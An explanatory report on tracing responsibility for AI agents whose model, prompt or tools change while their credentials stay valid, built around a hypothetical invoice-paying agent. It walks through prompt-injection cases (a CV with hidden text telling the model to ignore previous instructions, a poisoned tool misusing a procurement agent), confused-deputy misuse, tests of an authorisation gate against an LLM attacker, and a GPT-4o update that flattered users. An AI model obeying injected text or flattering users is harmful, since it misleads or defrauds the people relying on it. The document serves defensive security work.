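# Accountability for AI agents whose model, prompt or tools can change under the same credentials

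## What a credential says about an agent, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions, memory and tools that let it take actions such as reading mail, changing code or moving money. To do this, the agent needs a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that a service accepts as proof of who is calling. The credential usually identifies an account or an application, but rarely the model, its instructions or the tools it can reach. The agent's operator, the organisation that sets it up and runs it, can therefore replace any of these while every permission stays valid, a change this report calls a swap. Sometimes another company makes the swap without telling the operator.

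Swapping an agent's model, prompt or tools matters for accountability because investigators usually start from the credential when they trace a computer's actions. They take the account name from a log entry, look up the account, and find the person or department it belongs to. These steps still work after a swap, but the agent that acted may have little in common with the one somebody approved.

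### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical company's accounts department uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent may read one inbox, draft payments, and pay suppliers on an approved list up to 5,000 euros per payment. A person must approve anything larger.

The model is the core of the agent. It is a large file of numbers, adjusted through training to produce a likely continuation of a given text. The model provider, the company that trains or serves the model, often keeps the file on its own machines and sells access to it. A model cannot make payments on its own. Most models are also stateless by default, meaning they retain nothing from one request to the next, as Australia's Digital Transformation Agency notes in its guidance on agents.

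Four other parts make up for this. The system prompt is text the model receives with every request, for example an instruction to match each invoice to a purchase order and to ask a human if the amounts differ. Tools are functions outside the model that, as Singapore's GovTech defines them, let it retrieve information, execute actions and affect external systems. Memory is a data store that lasts across interactions, here notes on each supplier. The surrounding code sends the model the system prompt, the new email and a description of each tool. The model replies with a structured request, such as one to pay 1,940 euros to supplier 112. The code carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

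The code around the model holds the credential, so the model chooses the action but normally never handles the token that makes it possible. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that this separation strains older security assumptions, because the user who made the request, the actor that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different.

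| Part | In the invoice agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model rented from a provider | The provider, by altering what it serves; the company, by choosing another |
| System prompt | Rules for matching and paying invoices | The company, or the vendor if the company bought the agent ready-made |
| Tools | An inbox reader, a payment drafter, a payment sender | The company, by adding or removing tools; whoever runs each tool, by changing its code or description |
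| Memory | Notes on suppliers and past invoices | The agent, as it works; the company; indirectly, anyone whose emails end up in the notes |
| Surrounding code | The loop that calls the model and holds the token | The company, and the developers of any software library in the loop |

These five parts make up the agent's configuration. Surapani and colleagues describe the operator as the party that selects the models and tools, sets policies, provisions credentials and assumes operational responsibility. The company is responsible for the whole agent, but the table shows that outsiders can change most of it.

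### Permissions, tokens and signatures

In security engineering, a principal is any person, organisation or program to which an action or a permission is attributed. Authentication establishes which principal is calling. Authorisation decides whether that principal may do what it asks, so a caller can prove its identity and still have no right to make a payment. Delegation is the passing of authority from one principal to another, ideally in a narrower form. Accountability means that someone can trace an action to a principal who has to explain and answer for it. Surapani and colleagues say that every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

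In the example, the finance director decides what the agent may do, and the company records the decision. That recorded decision is the grant, and the token carries it to the mail and payment services.

Most such tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can. OAuth is a widely used set of rules for letting a program act on an account without the owner's password. The program asks the account's owner for permission and receives proof of consent. It exchanges that proof for a token at an authorisation server, then presents the token to the service, which checks it and serves the request. In Jones and Hardt's example, the token lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token, which a program can use to get a new access token when the old one expires.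 A short lifetime limits the damage from theft but does little about changes to the model, prompt or tools, since refreshing the token requires no new human decision and no statement of which model is running.

A service also needs to know that nobody has altered the token. One of the two tools engineers use for this is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a different one. Hash functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, which means a hash can stand in for the exact contents of a system prompt or a model file. But comparing hashes doesn't show how much a file has changed, because correcting a comma and reversing a payment rule each produce an unrelated string.

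To make a digital signature, the signer combines a private key with the message (in practice, with its hash), and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. If someone changes the message, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly these contents. It doesn't show that the contents are true, because an issuer can sign a credential that names the wrong model.

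### The invoice agent's token

Jones and Hardt leave the contents of a token to whoever builds the system. The invoice agent's might look like this, in simplified form and without its signature:

```
issuer:    the company's authorisation server
account:   accounts-payable
client:    invoice-agent
services:  mail, payments
scope:     read inbox; draft payments; send payments
payees:    approved suppliers
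limit:     5,000 euros per payment
expires:   one hour after issue
```

This token is better than many. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary permission labels such as "email.send" don't include the task or the recipient. In a plainer system, the payment service would have to keep the payee list and the limit in its own records. The client line is also useful. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. With a shared key, the log may not distinguish the invoice agent from the holiday-booking agent.

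Suppose the company switches to a cheaper model on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent pays an approved supplier 4,800 euros for an invoice it had already paid the week before. The payment service checks the signature, expiry time, payee and amount, finds them all valid, and sends the money. The token shows which account paid, under which client name and within what limits, but not which model made the payment, under which system prompt, or with which tools available. If the company keeps careful deployment records, it might be able to work this out, but the payment service and the supplier don't have those records.

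*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for people to be able to trace the agent behind an action, the party it was acting for, and the authority it had been given. The token does well at identifying the party and the authority, but it supplies only a label for the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly criticizes most existing agent identity schemes for treating identity as "an extrinsic label" that third parties vouch for, with no cryptographic tie between the running agent and its model.

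Part of the difficulty is that "the agent's identity" can mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four, and a system can record one accurately while omitting the others. Model identity concerns the trained file, which a hash could identify. Agent identity concerns the set-up, including the system prompt and tools. Workload identity concerns the process running on a particular machine at a particular time. Delegated identity concerns what a person or organisation has authorised, and this is what the invoice agent's token carries.

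Adding the missing information to a credential would help an investigator, but it would not make the agent safe. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so even perfect proof of an agent's identity does not guarantee how it will behave. A token with the model's exact hash would have shown the company which model paid the duplicate invoice, but it would not have stopped the payment.

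### What a tool call carries

The information might travel some other way, perhaps with the request itself. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external data and tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month.

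The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement of the July version includes a sample request that calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The request identifies the caller as "my-app", version 1.0, but doesn't name a model, because the standard fields listed in the protocol's *Overview* (2026) don't include one for it. Every request must state the protocol version and the features that the calling program supports, and may also give the program's name and version. Developers can add other fields, so a company could send a model name, but the receiving tool would have to be programmed to use it.

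Even the program's name is weak evidence. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, senders report the name themselves, the protocol does not verify it, and nobody should rely on it for security decisions. The July version dropped the opening handshake, and servers must now treat every request independently of earlier ones. Two consecutive calls from "my-app 1.0" could come from different models and look the same.

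### Instructions that arrive by post

An investigator who recovered the invoice agent's system prompt would still not have every instruction the agent received, since others may have arrived by email. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The equivalent for the invoice agent is a PDF with a line in white type asking for immediate payment.

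David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how models work. A language model predicts what comes next in a single run of text, with no built-in difference between the operator's words and a stranger's, whereas a database can keep commands separate from data. He thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete fix, and advises developers to limit what an agent can do with non-AI safeguards. Training models to prioritise genuine instructions is a partial defence, but swapping the model can weaken or strengthen that defence while the token stays the same.

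*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from allied countries, describes a hypothetical case similar to that of the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at first deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments (security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy). The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity.

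### Employees, ordinary software and agents

Companies have long given out payment authority, mostly to people. An accounts clerk's login is tied to one person's judgement. If the clerk resigns, the company closes the login and interviews a successor before opening a new one. Clerks can grow tired or careless, or take bribes, but the clerk who made Tuesday's payment is still there on Friday to answer questions, and the law can hold that clerk to account. An agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, and its model, prompt and credentials can all change.

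Ordinary software is a closer comparison, since developers update programs under unchanged accounts all the time. In many cases the owner decides when to install an update and can test it first, although online software often changes without its customers' consent. Surapani and colleagues also describe a conventional program as doing stable work on predefined resources, whereas an agent interprets a goal and chooses among its tools as it goes. A bad update to a payroll program tends to produce the same error repeatedly, which testers can look for. But a new model in the invoice agent may handle a thousand invoices just as the old one did and then treat a reminder letter as a new bill.

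The duplicate payment of 4,800 euros leaves the company with three questions. The first is whether the permission still held. The finance director approved an agent that ran on a different model, and Surapani and colleagues list a change of model or prompt among the reasons to revoke a credential, along with leaked keys and poisoned memory. But if every change cancelled every permission, invoice payments would stop each time someone fixed a typo in the system prompt. The second question is whether the company can tell from the record what acted. The third is who answers for the harm if the company chose the model, a vendor wrote the code, and the provider altered the model after both had tested it. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, even if a complete log identified the model that paid the supplier twice, the company and the provider could still dispute who owes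 the 4,800 euros.

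## How the model, prompt or tools change while the credential stays valid

Besides the token in the example above, the invoice agent needs a second credential, an API key, to send requests to the model provider. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands one program uses to call another.) Each request includes the name of a model, and the reply usually includes the name of the model that answered, but the payment service receives neither message.

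The company may still be able to work out which model was in use when a payment went out. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how customers can download their usage broken down by API key and model. The company could compare this record with the times of its payments, but it wouldn't show an edited system prompt or a new tool.

### Model names that move

An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a new version, whereas a snapshot is a name for one fixed version. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI moved `chat-latest`, the alias for the model behind ChatGPT, to a new snapshot and noted the change in its public changelog. It advises developers to use its GPT-6 models for production work instead. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but the only name it lists for this model is the alias, so developers have no dated version to keep using.

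An alias can also point to another alias. According to *OpenAI* (2026), a listing by the model reseller OpenRouter, OpenRouter's alias `gpt-chat-latest` points to `chat-latest`, and customers receive new versions automatically. A company that bought access through OpenRouter could have received October's model without changing its code or API key.

The same alias can select different models on different platforms. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists the versions behind the aliases in Claude Code, its coding agent. `sonnet` selects Sonnet 5.5 through Anthropic's API, Sonnet 4.6 through its platform on Amazon's cloud, and Sonnet 4.5 through Microsoft Foundry. Moving an agent to another cloud can therefore change its model even if the settings file stays the same.

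Choosing an exact version helps, although Claude Code has undone that choice for some users. For people who connected directly to Anthropic, the first run of version 2.1.257 or later replaced a saved choice of Fable 5 in their personal settings with the alias `fable`, which pointed to Fable 5.1 by default. The program displayed "(auto-updated)" once. It did not change project settings or settings that an organisation managed centrally.

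A list of approved models is the closest thing many companies have to a written approval of a model, but it can allow models that did not exist when the administrator wrote it. An administrator who permits `claude-fable-5` also permits Fable 5.1, because Claude Code accepts any model name that begins with the entry. Anthropic has added a setting that makes each entry match only the version it names, but versions of Claude Code before 2.1.283 ignore it.

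### Several models in one task

Some software switches models partway through a job. Claude Code's `opusplan` setting uses an Opus model to plan and a Sonnet model to carry out the plan. If the invoice agent worked this way, one model might decide a payment was due and another might fill in the amount, both under the same token. The company would have chosen this arrangement, but a log with one model name per agent would be wrong for part of the work.

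A fallback is another model that takes over when the requested one fails or refuses to answer. In Claude Code, an operator can list up to three fallbacks for when the main model is overloaded or unavailable. The program shows a notice when it switches, then tries the main model again at the next message. Its status screen doesn't list the fallbacks, so users may first learn from the notice that any were set up.

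Refusals can also trigger a switch. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, alongside its stronger models. If a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, Claude's apps rerun the request on the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the apps do this by default, notify the user and label the answer. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web results. A stranger's email could therefore change which model handles the rest of an inbox. This may happen by accident, for example if a security firm attached a technical report to its invoice.

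Developers who use the API have to turn on this kind of fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply then names the model that answered, a marker shows where one model handed over to another, and a usage record lists each attempt. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies carry no marker, since no model refused, so anyone checking only for markers would miss them. The model name and usage record still show which model answered. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

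Notices of model changes are less useful when an agent runs unattended. Claude Code warns users when a model is due to retire or when it maps their request to a newer version, but it omits the written warning when the output is in JSON, a format for other programs to read. Developers can find the actual model in the `modelUsage` field, but an unattended agent's code would have to save that field.

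### Changes behind a fixed name

A snapshot fixes the model but not the systems around it. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights (the numbers in the model file) and configuration of a model ID never change, and that any updated version gets a new ID. The promise does not cover surrounding systems such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each piece of text from the model's predictions. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these systems occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

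When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host and alter the model. A host may fine-tune it by training it further on new examples, or quantise it by storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. Either change gives the file a different hash, but the host could keep the model's old name. Customers can't check the hash because the file is on the host's machines, but they can run tests from outside, which a later section covers.

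Cloud companies can also replace one model version with another. On Microsoft Foundry, programs call a model by a deployment name. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, from the tracking service Change Radar, reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before it retired them. An operator who missed the announcement could have found a different model behind the same deployment name.

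### Prompts, tools and memory

System prompts are easier to change than models, because anyone with access to the text can edit it. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. Grok kept posting from the same account. xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can compare the published versions, but they have to trust that Grok uses them.

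Where a company keeps the prompt affects what its records contain. OpenAI used to let developers store prompts on its servers as reusable objects, so a team could edit an agent's instructions without touching its code. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut this feature down on 30 November and told developers to move the text into their own applications. An edit to the prompt can then go through the same review as any other code change.

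A tool's supplier can change what it does. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, secretly copied every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had behaved as expected. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package. The email credentials stayed valid, and Postmark had no reason to reject a message with one extra recipient. A supplier can also change a tool's description. Since the model reads the description when it chooses a tool, new wording can alter its choices even if the code stays the same.

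An agent's memory can change without a new deployment. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has permission to diagnose a failed test and stores untrusted tool output as a rule for later use. The altered agent keeps its access for as long as the permission continues. The paper also cites research in which even harmless experience made agents less safe in high-risk settings. It is theoretical and reports no real incident, but the invoice agent could be altered in the same way. It could store a note that supplier 112 always requires same-day payment, which might come from the supplier or from a fraudster.

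The table below leaves out the access token, because none of these changes alters it.

| Route | Who makes the change | Who learns of it | Where it may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a new version | The model provider | Readers of the provider's changelog | The changelog; the model name in the reply, if it gives the exact version |
| A router or planning mode chooses among models | Software, under the operator's or provider's settings | The operator, if it chose the arrangement | The model name in each reply |
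| A fallback takes over | The agent's software or the provider | People using an app, through a notice; otherwise only code that checks | The model name and usage record in the reply |
| The host fine-tunes or quantises the model, or changes its filters | Whoever serves the model | Often nobody outside the host | Sometimes only in the agent's behaviour |
| Someone edits the system prompt | The operator or vendor, or an intruder | Whoever reviews the edit | The prompt's version history, if one exists |
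| A tool's code or description changes | Whoever publishes or runs the tool | Operators who compare versions | The package version; a saved copy of the tool manifest, the list of tools with their versions, descriptions and permissions |
| Memory builds up | The agent, from what people send it | Usually nobody | The memory store, if it keeps dated entries |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The best-documented forced swap began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company received a US export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time to suspend access by any foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers and leaving its other models available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that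 the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The order quickly affected resellers. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from Amazon's cloud business that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. On 13 June the web-hosting company Netlify reported that requests for Fable 5 through its gateway were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). An agent with a working fallback could continue with another model, but one without a fallback stopped until somebody changed its settings. The order did not cancel either agent's permissions to read mail or move money.

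*A US export directive swapped the model running me* (2026), posted under the name of the developer Colin Easton but narrated by an AI agent called ColonistOne, describes the agent's move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The agent writes that it can't tell from the inside which model is producing its words and relies on its operator for this information. The operator also types the model name into the agent's public profile by hand. Anthropic's statement confirms that Fable 5 was withdrawn and that Opus 4.8 remained available, but it doesn't establish what this agent was running before or after. The post wrongly suggests that the operator lost access because he was in Britain, since Anthropic cut off Americans too.

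The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the order, but Anthropic warned that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When a request was blocked, the user would see a notice and the request would go to Opus 4.8. An agent that returned to Fable 5 on 1 July could therefore refuse work it had accepted on 11 June, even though the model name was the same.

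### GPT-4o's updates and retirement

OpenAI made a less visible change on 25 April 2025, when it updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began to reverse the update on 28 April. OpenAI later said that its tests had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

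GPT-4o's retirement changed the model under assistants that customers had already built. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API at that time. It let business customers keep using the model until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and, in some cases, tools. A custom GPT that stayed in use after that date had to run on another model, even if its owner changed nothing else.

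### How far behaviour moves between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) measured the effect of new versions by comparing the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. It answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. The share of its programs that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code, which a person would have deleted in seconds but which would have made an unattended program fail.

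The same study tested a simple agent that looked up information to answer multi-step questions. With the agent's code and instructions unchanged, the share of questions GPT-4 answered exactly rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while GPT-3.5's share fell by about nine percentage points. In March, GPT-4 had often replied in a format that the agent's code could not read. These models are now very old, so the sizes of the differences are weak evidence about current ones. The result is still relevant to swapping models, because the agent's success depended on both the model's ability and how well it fitted the surrounding code.

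An improved average can also hide new mistakes. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". Suppose the invoice agent's old model handled 950 of 1,000 test invoices correctly and the new one handles 970. The new model may have fixed 35 errors and introduced 15 others, which the company's existing checks may not cover. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on for the newer model that reduced negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2, two generations of a Meta model, by up to 40%. Some remained, so to find them an operator has to compare individual cases instead of overall scores.

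Developers report similar problems outside the laboratory. A 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, which is anecdotal evidence, describes voice agents getting worse in languages other than English. It compares `gpt-realtime-mini` with an older dated snapshot, which is possible only because the older version has a fixed name.

### Notice and retirement

Providers eventually withdraw snapshots too. Anthropic now gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and emails customers using the model on its API. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, from 2025, gave six months as the general figure. Current notice periods are close to the minimum. For example, Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Requests to a retired model on the Claude API fail with an error, which at least prevents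 a silent substitution.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. However, OpenAI gave only three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 January 2027. Its schedule gives no reason for the shorter period. Companies that rent models through another host may get less warning, since DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* allows only 14 days.

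A shutdown notice can give a clear date but leave doubt about which model names it covers. In *Clarification needed*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether the shutdown of `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` would also shut down the alias `gpt-5-mini`. OpenAI's schedule lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026. If the alias had stayed available, the developer could have switched to it to avoid an outage, but would have given up control over later versions.

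These policies cover planned retirements, so they would not have helped in June 2026, when customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks with at most a few hours' notice. Anthropic lists that model as available until at least June 2027. Planned retirements also come before many permissions expire. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 twelve months after the date in its model name, and Sonnet 4.5 fourteen months after the date in its name. A company that approves an invoice agent for two years should expect to replace the agent's model within that time, even if it pins a snapshot on the first day.

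## How an agent is led to misuse its own authority

If an email asks the invoice agent to use its access for someone who has no right to it, a new model may respond differently from the old one. A program that complies is called a confused deputy. The engineer Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier involving a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form a computer can run.

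### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare, Hardy's employer at the time, sold time on shared computers. It kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX, and customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. To learn which features of the programming language customers used, Tymshare had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Staff gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write to STAT, but the license let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held BILL, the file with Tymshare's billing information.

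A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and entered it as the place for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because of the compiler's licence. The compiler then overwrote the billing information.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and its name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one.

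The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the licence, although the code had not changed. Replacing the invoice agent's model is the reverse case, because the program changes and its permissions stay the same. Either way, a reviewer who looks only at the part that changed can miss the fault, which lies in the combination of program and permissions.

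Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The customer who started it lent it the right to write to the customer's files, and the licence gave it the right to write to SYSX. The compiler should have used the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one to apply. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and others needed authority over things that were not files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

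### Access lists and capabilities

Many systems control access to a resource with an access list, a record attached to the resource that names everyone allowed to use it. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, retell Hardy's case in these terms. The billing file's list lets the compiler write to the file and keeps ordinary users out. When the compiler tries to open the file, the system checks the list and correctly finds that the compiler may write to it. The list has no entry for the compiler acting on behalf of a particular customer.

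The system could require both the compiler and the customer to have permission. That would protect BILL but also stop the compiler from recording its statistics, since customers had no right to write to STAT either.

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it only for statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file. The customer would have no capability for BILL to supply, and the file's name alone wouldn't give access to it. The compiler would no longer have to work out whose authority applied, because each request for debugging output would include the capability for writing it.

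The invoice agent could work in a similar way. For each order, the purchasing department could issue a capability that allows one payment to that supplier, up to the value of the order. An email requesting money would not give the agent the right to pay. This would also have prevented the duplicate payment of 4,800 euros, because the first payment would have used up the capability. The model would still have some discretion, because an agent with capabilities for fifty open orders could follow an email's instructions to pay one of them before the goods arrived.

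Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system, and found that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. He also warned that adding capabilities to an older design could combine the disadvantages of both. Anyone who holds the invoice agent's bearer token can use it, as with a capability, but the token covers a whole inbox and every approved supplier. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) points out that possession of a token does not tie its use to the authority behind a particular request. The agent can therefore use the same token for the finance director's request and a stranger's.

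### A definition for agents

A formal version of the problem appears in the work of Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They represent permissions as a set of pairs, R, in which each pair means that one party may access another party or resource. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user who has logged in, and two conditions hold:

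```
(user, resource)  is not in R
(agent, resource) is in R
```

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee can't open the human resources database, but the agent can, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent shows the salaries, it has used its own permission when it should have used the employee's. Better authentication would not have helped, because the system had correctly identified the employee.

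Neither condition depends on which model the agent uses, so an agent that could be misused before its model is replaced can still be misused afterward. However, the new model may carry out improper requests more or less often.

Siu and colleagues reserve the term "confused deputy" for requests from authenticated users. They call an instruction indirect prompt injection when it comes from an outsider's email and does not serve the user's task. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy problem, because the agent acts on text from an untrusted source with the authority of the person who set the task.

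*Proof-of-Continuity* adds to the definition that the deputy must act because of the request, as the compiler did when it overwrote BILL. The definition still covers legitimate work. When a customer ran the compiler, it wrote statistics to STAT, which the customer couldn't do, and nobody at Tymshare objected. Likewise, when an agent properly pays an invoice, it sends money from the company's account because a supplier asked for it, which the supplier couldn't do. The definition shows where misuse is possible, but telling misuse from ordinary work requires a further rule about what the agent may do for whom.

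The model is poorly suited to enforcing that rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction. An external monitor would need to identify which text led to an action, which Siu and colleagues describe as an open research problem. The company can avoid this problem by checking the action itself just before the surrounding code carries it out.

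### What three agent frameworks check

Many developers build the code around a model from a framework, a ready-made set of software parts. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the independent security researcher David Mellafe Zuvic examined specific versions of the public source code of three frameworks to see whether, by default, they check the values in a model's request against a policy before the tool runs. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are general-purpose frameworks, while the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

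LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex all limit which tools an agent can reach. The paper calls this capability gating, using "capability" more loosely than Hardy does. By default, none checks the values in each call against a policy. When a model in LangChain or LangGraph requests a tool, the code looks up the tool's name, usually checks that the inputs have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but does not treat the request as a security event.

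Checking the form of a request would stop the invoice agent from putting a word where an amount belongs, but it wouldn't catch a fraudster's account number, which has the same form as a supplier's. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions, and customers can restrict what a Stripe key allows. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the amount, the customer and other details as the model supplied them.

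The payment service can enforce the payee list and limit in the invoice agent's token. If the company wrote those rules only in the system prompt, only the model would enforce them, and each new model would enforce them differently.

Developers can add the missing check, and LangChain offers a way to require human approval. Mellafe Zuvic does not describe the findings as vulnerabilities in the frameworks, whose designs leave the check to the developer. The audit did not cover the software Stripe runs on its own servers, which may do more.

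### ScopeGate and the invoice agent

Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a control that sits between the model and the tools. It compares each requested call with rules the operator wrote, and no language model takes part in the decision. The table below applies its five checks to the invoice agent.

| Check | Rule for the invoice agent | Example of a call it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy must list the tool | A call to a new tool for issuing refunds |
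| Authorisation | The receiving account must be on the approved list | A payment to an unknown account |
| Money ceiling | The amount must be an ordinary number from 0 to 5,000 | A payment of 6,000 euros |
| Idempotency | The trusted software must attach a key, a reference that lets a service recognise a repeated request | A payment with no key |
| Default deny | Only a call that passes every other check may run | A call that causes an error during checking |

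The 6,000-euro payment might be legitimate, since the finance director allows larger payments with a person's approval. The company would need a separate route for those payments.

The duplicate payment of 4,800 euros is harder to catch because the tool, account and amount were all acceptable. ScopeGate's published procedure requires a key but does not check whether an earlier payment used the same one. To catch the duplicate, the company would have to base the key on the invoice number, and the payment service would have to store that key for at least a week.

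ScopeGate also depends on Mellafe Zuvic's rule that nothing in the policy may come from a model, even indirectly or at an earlier stage. Suppose the invoice agent could update suppliers' bank details when an email announced a change. A fraudster could then get an account onto the approved list, and later payments to it would pass every check.

In a demonstration with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account. LangChain's default code carried it out, but ScopeGate refused the same request. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass its checks. These tests had exposed a fault in an earlier prototype, which accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount.

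In another test, a language model, GLM-5.2, acted as the attacker and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. In 40 rounds it produced 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Of the other eleven requests, nine were malformed and two were harmless, and ScopeGate allowed the two harmless ones. A longer attack or a stronger attacker might succeed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but a control that wrongly refused one legitimate call in ten would still pass a test that small about a third of the time.

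ScopeGate's main advantage for a company that changes models is that it makes the same decision about the same call whichever model requested it. Its money ceiling is a simple case of an effect ceiling, the fixed outer limit on what a grant can allow. But ScopeGate protects only the calls that pass through it, and its ceiling applies to each payment separately, so ten payments of 4,900 euros to an approved supplier would all pass. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on the combined effect of many calls as one of the main gaps in current designs.

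### A cheaper model under the same permission

Mellafe Zuvic also summarises a comparison of 27 models, which tested how often each one tried to make an unauthorised call after reading text that asked for the call and presented it as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the sort a company might use for high-volume routine work, tried in 60.3% of trials on average. The average for fifteen flagship models was 18.9%.

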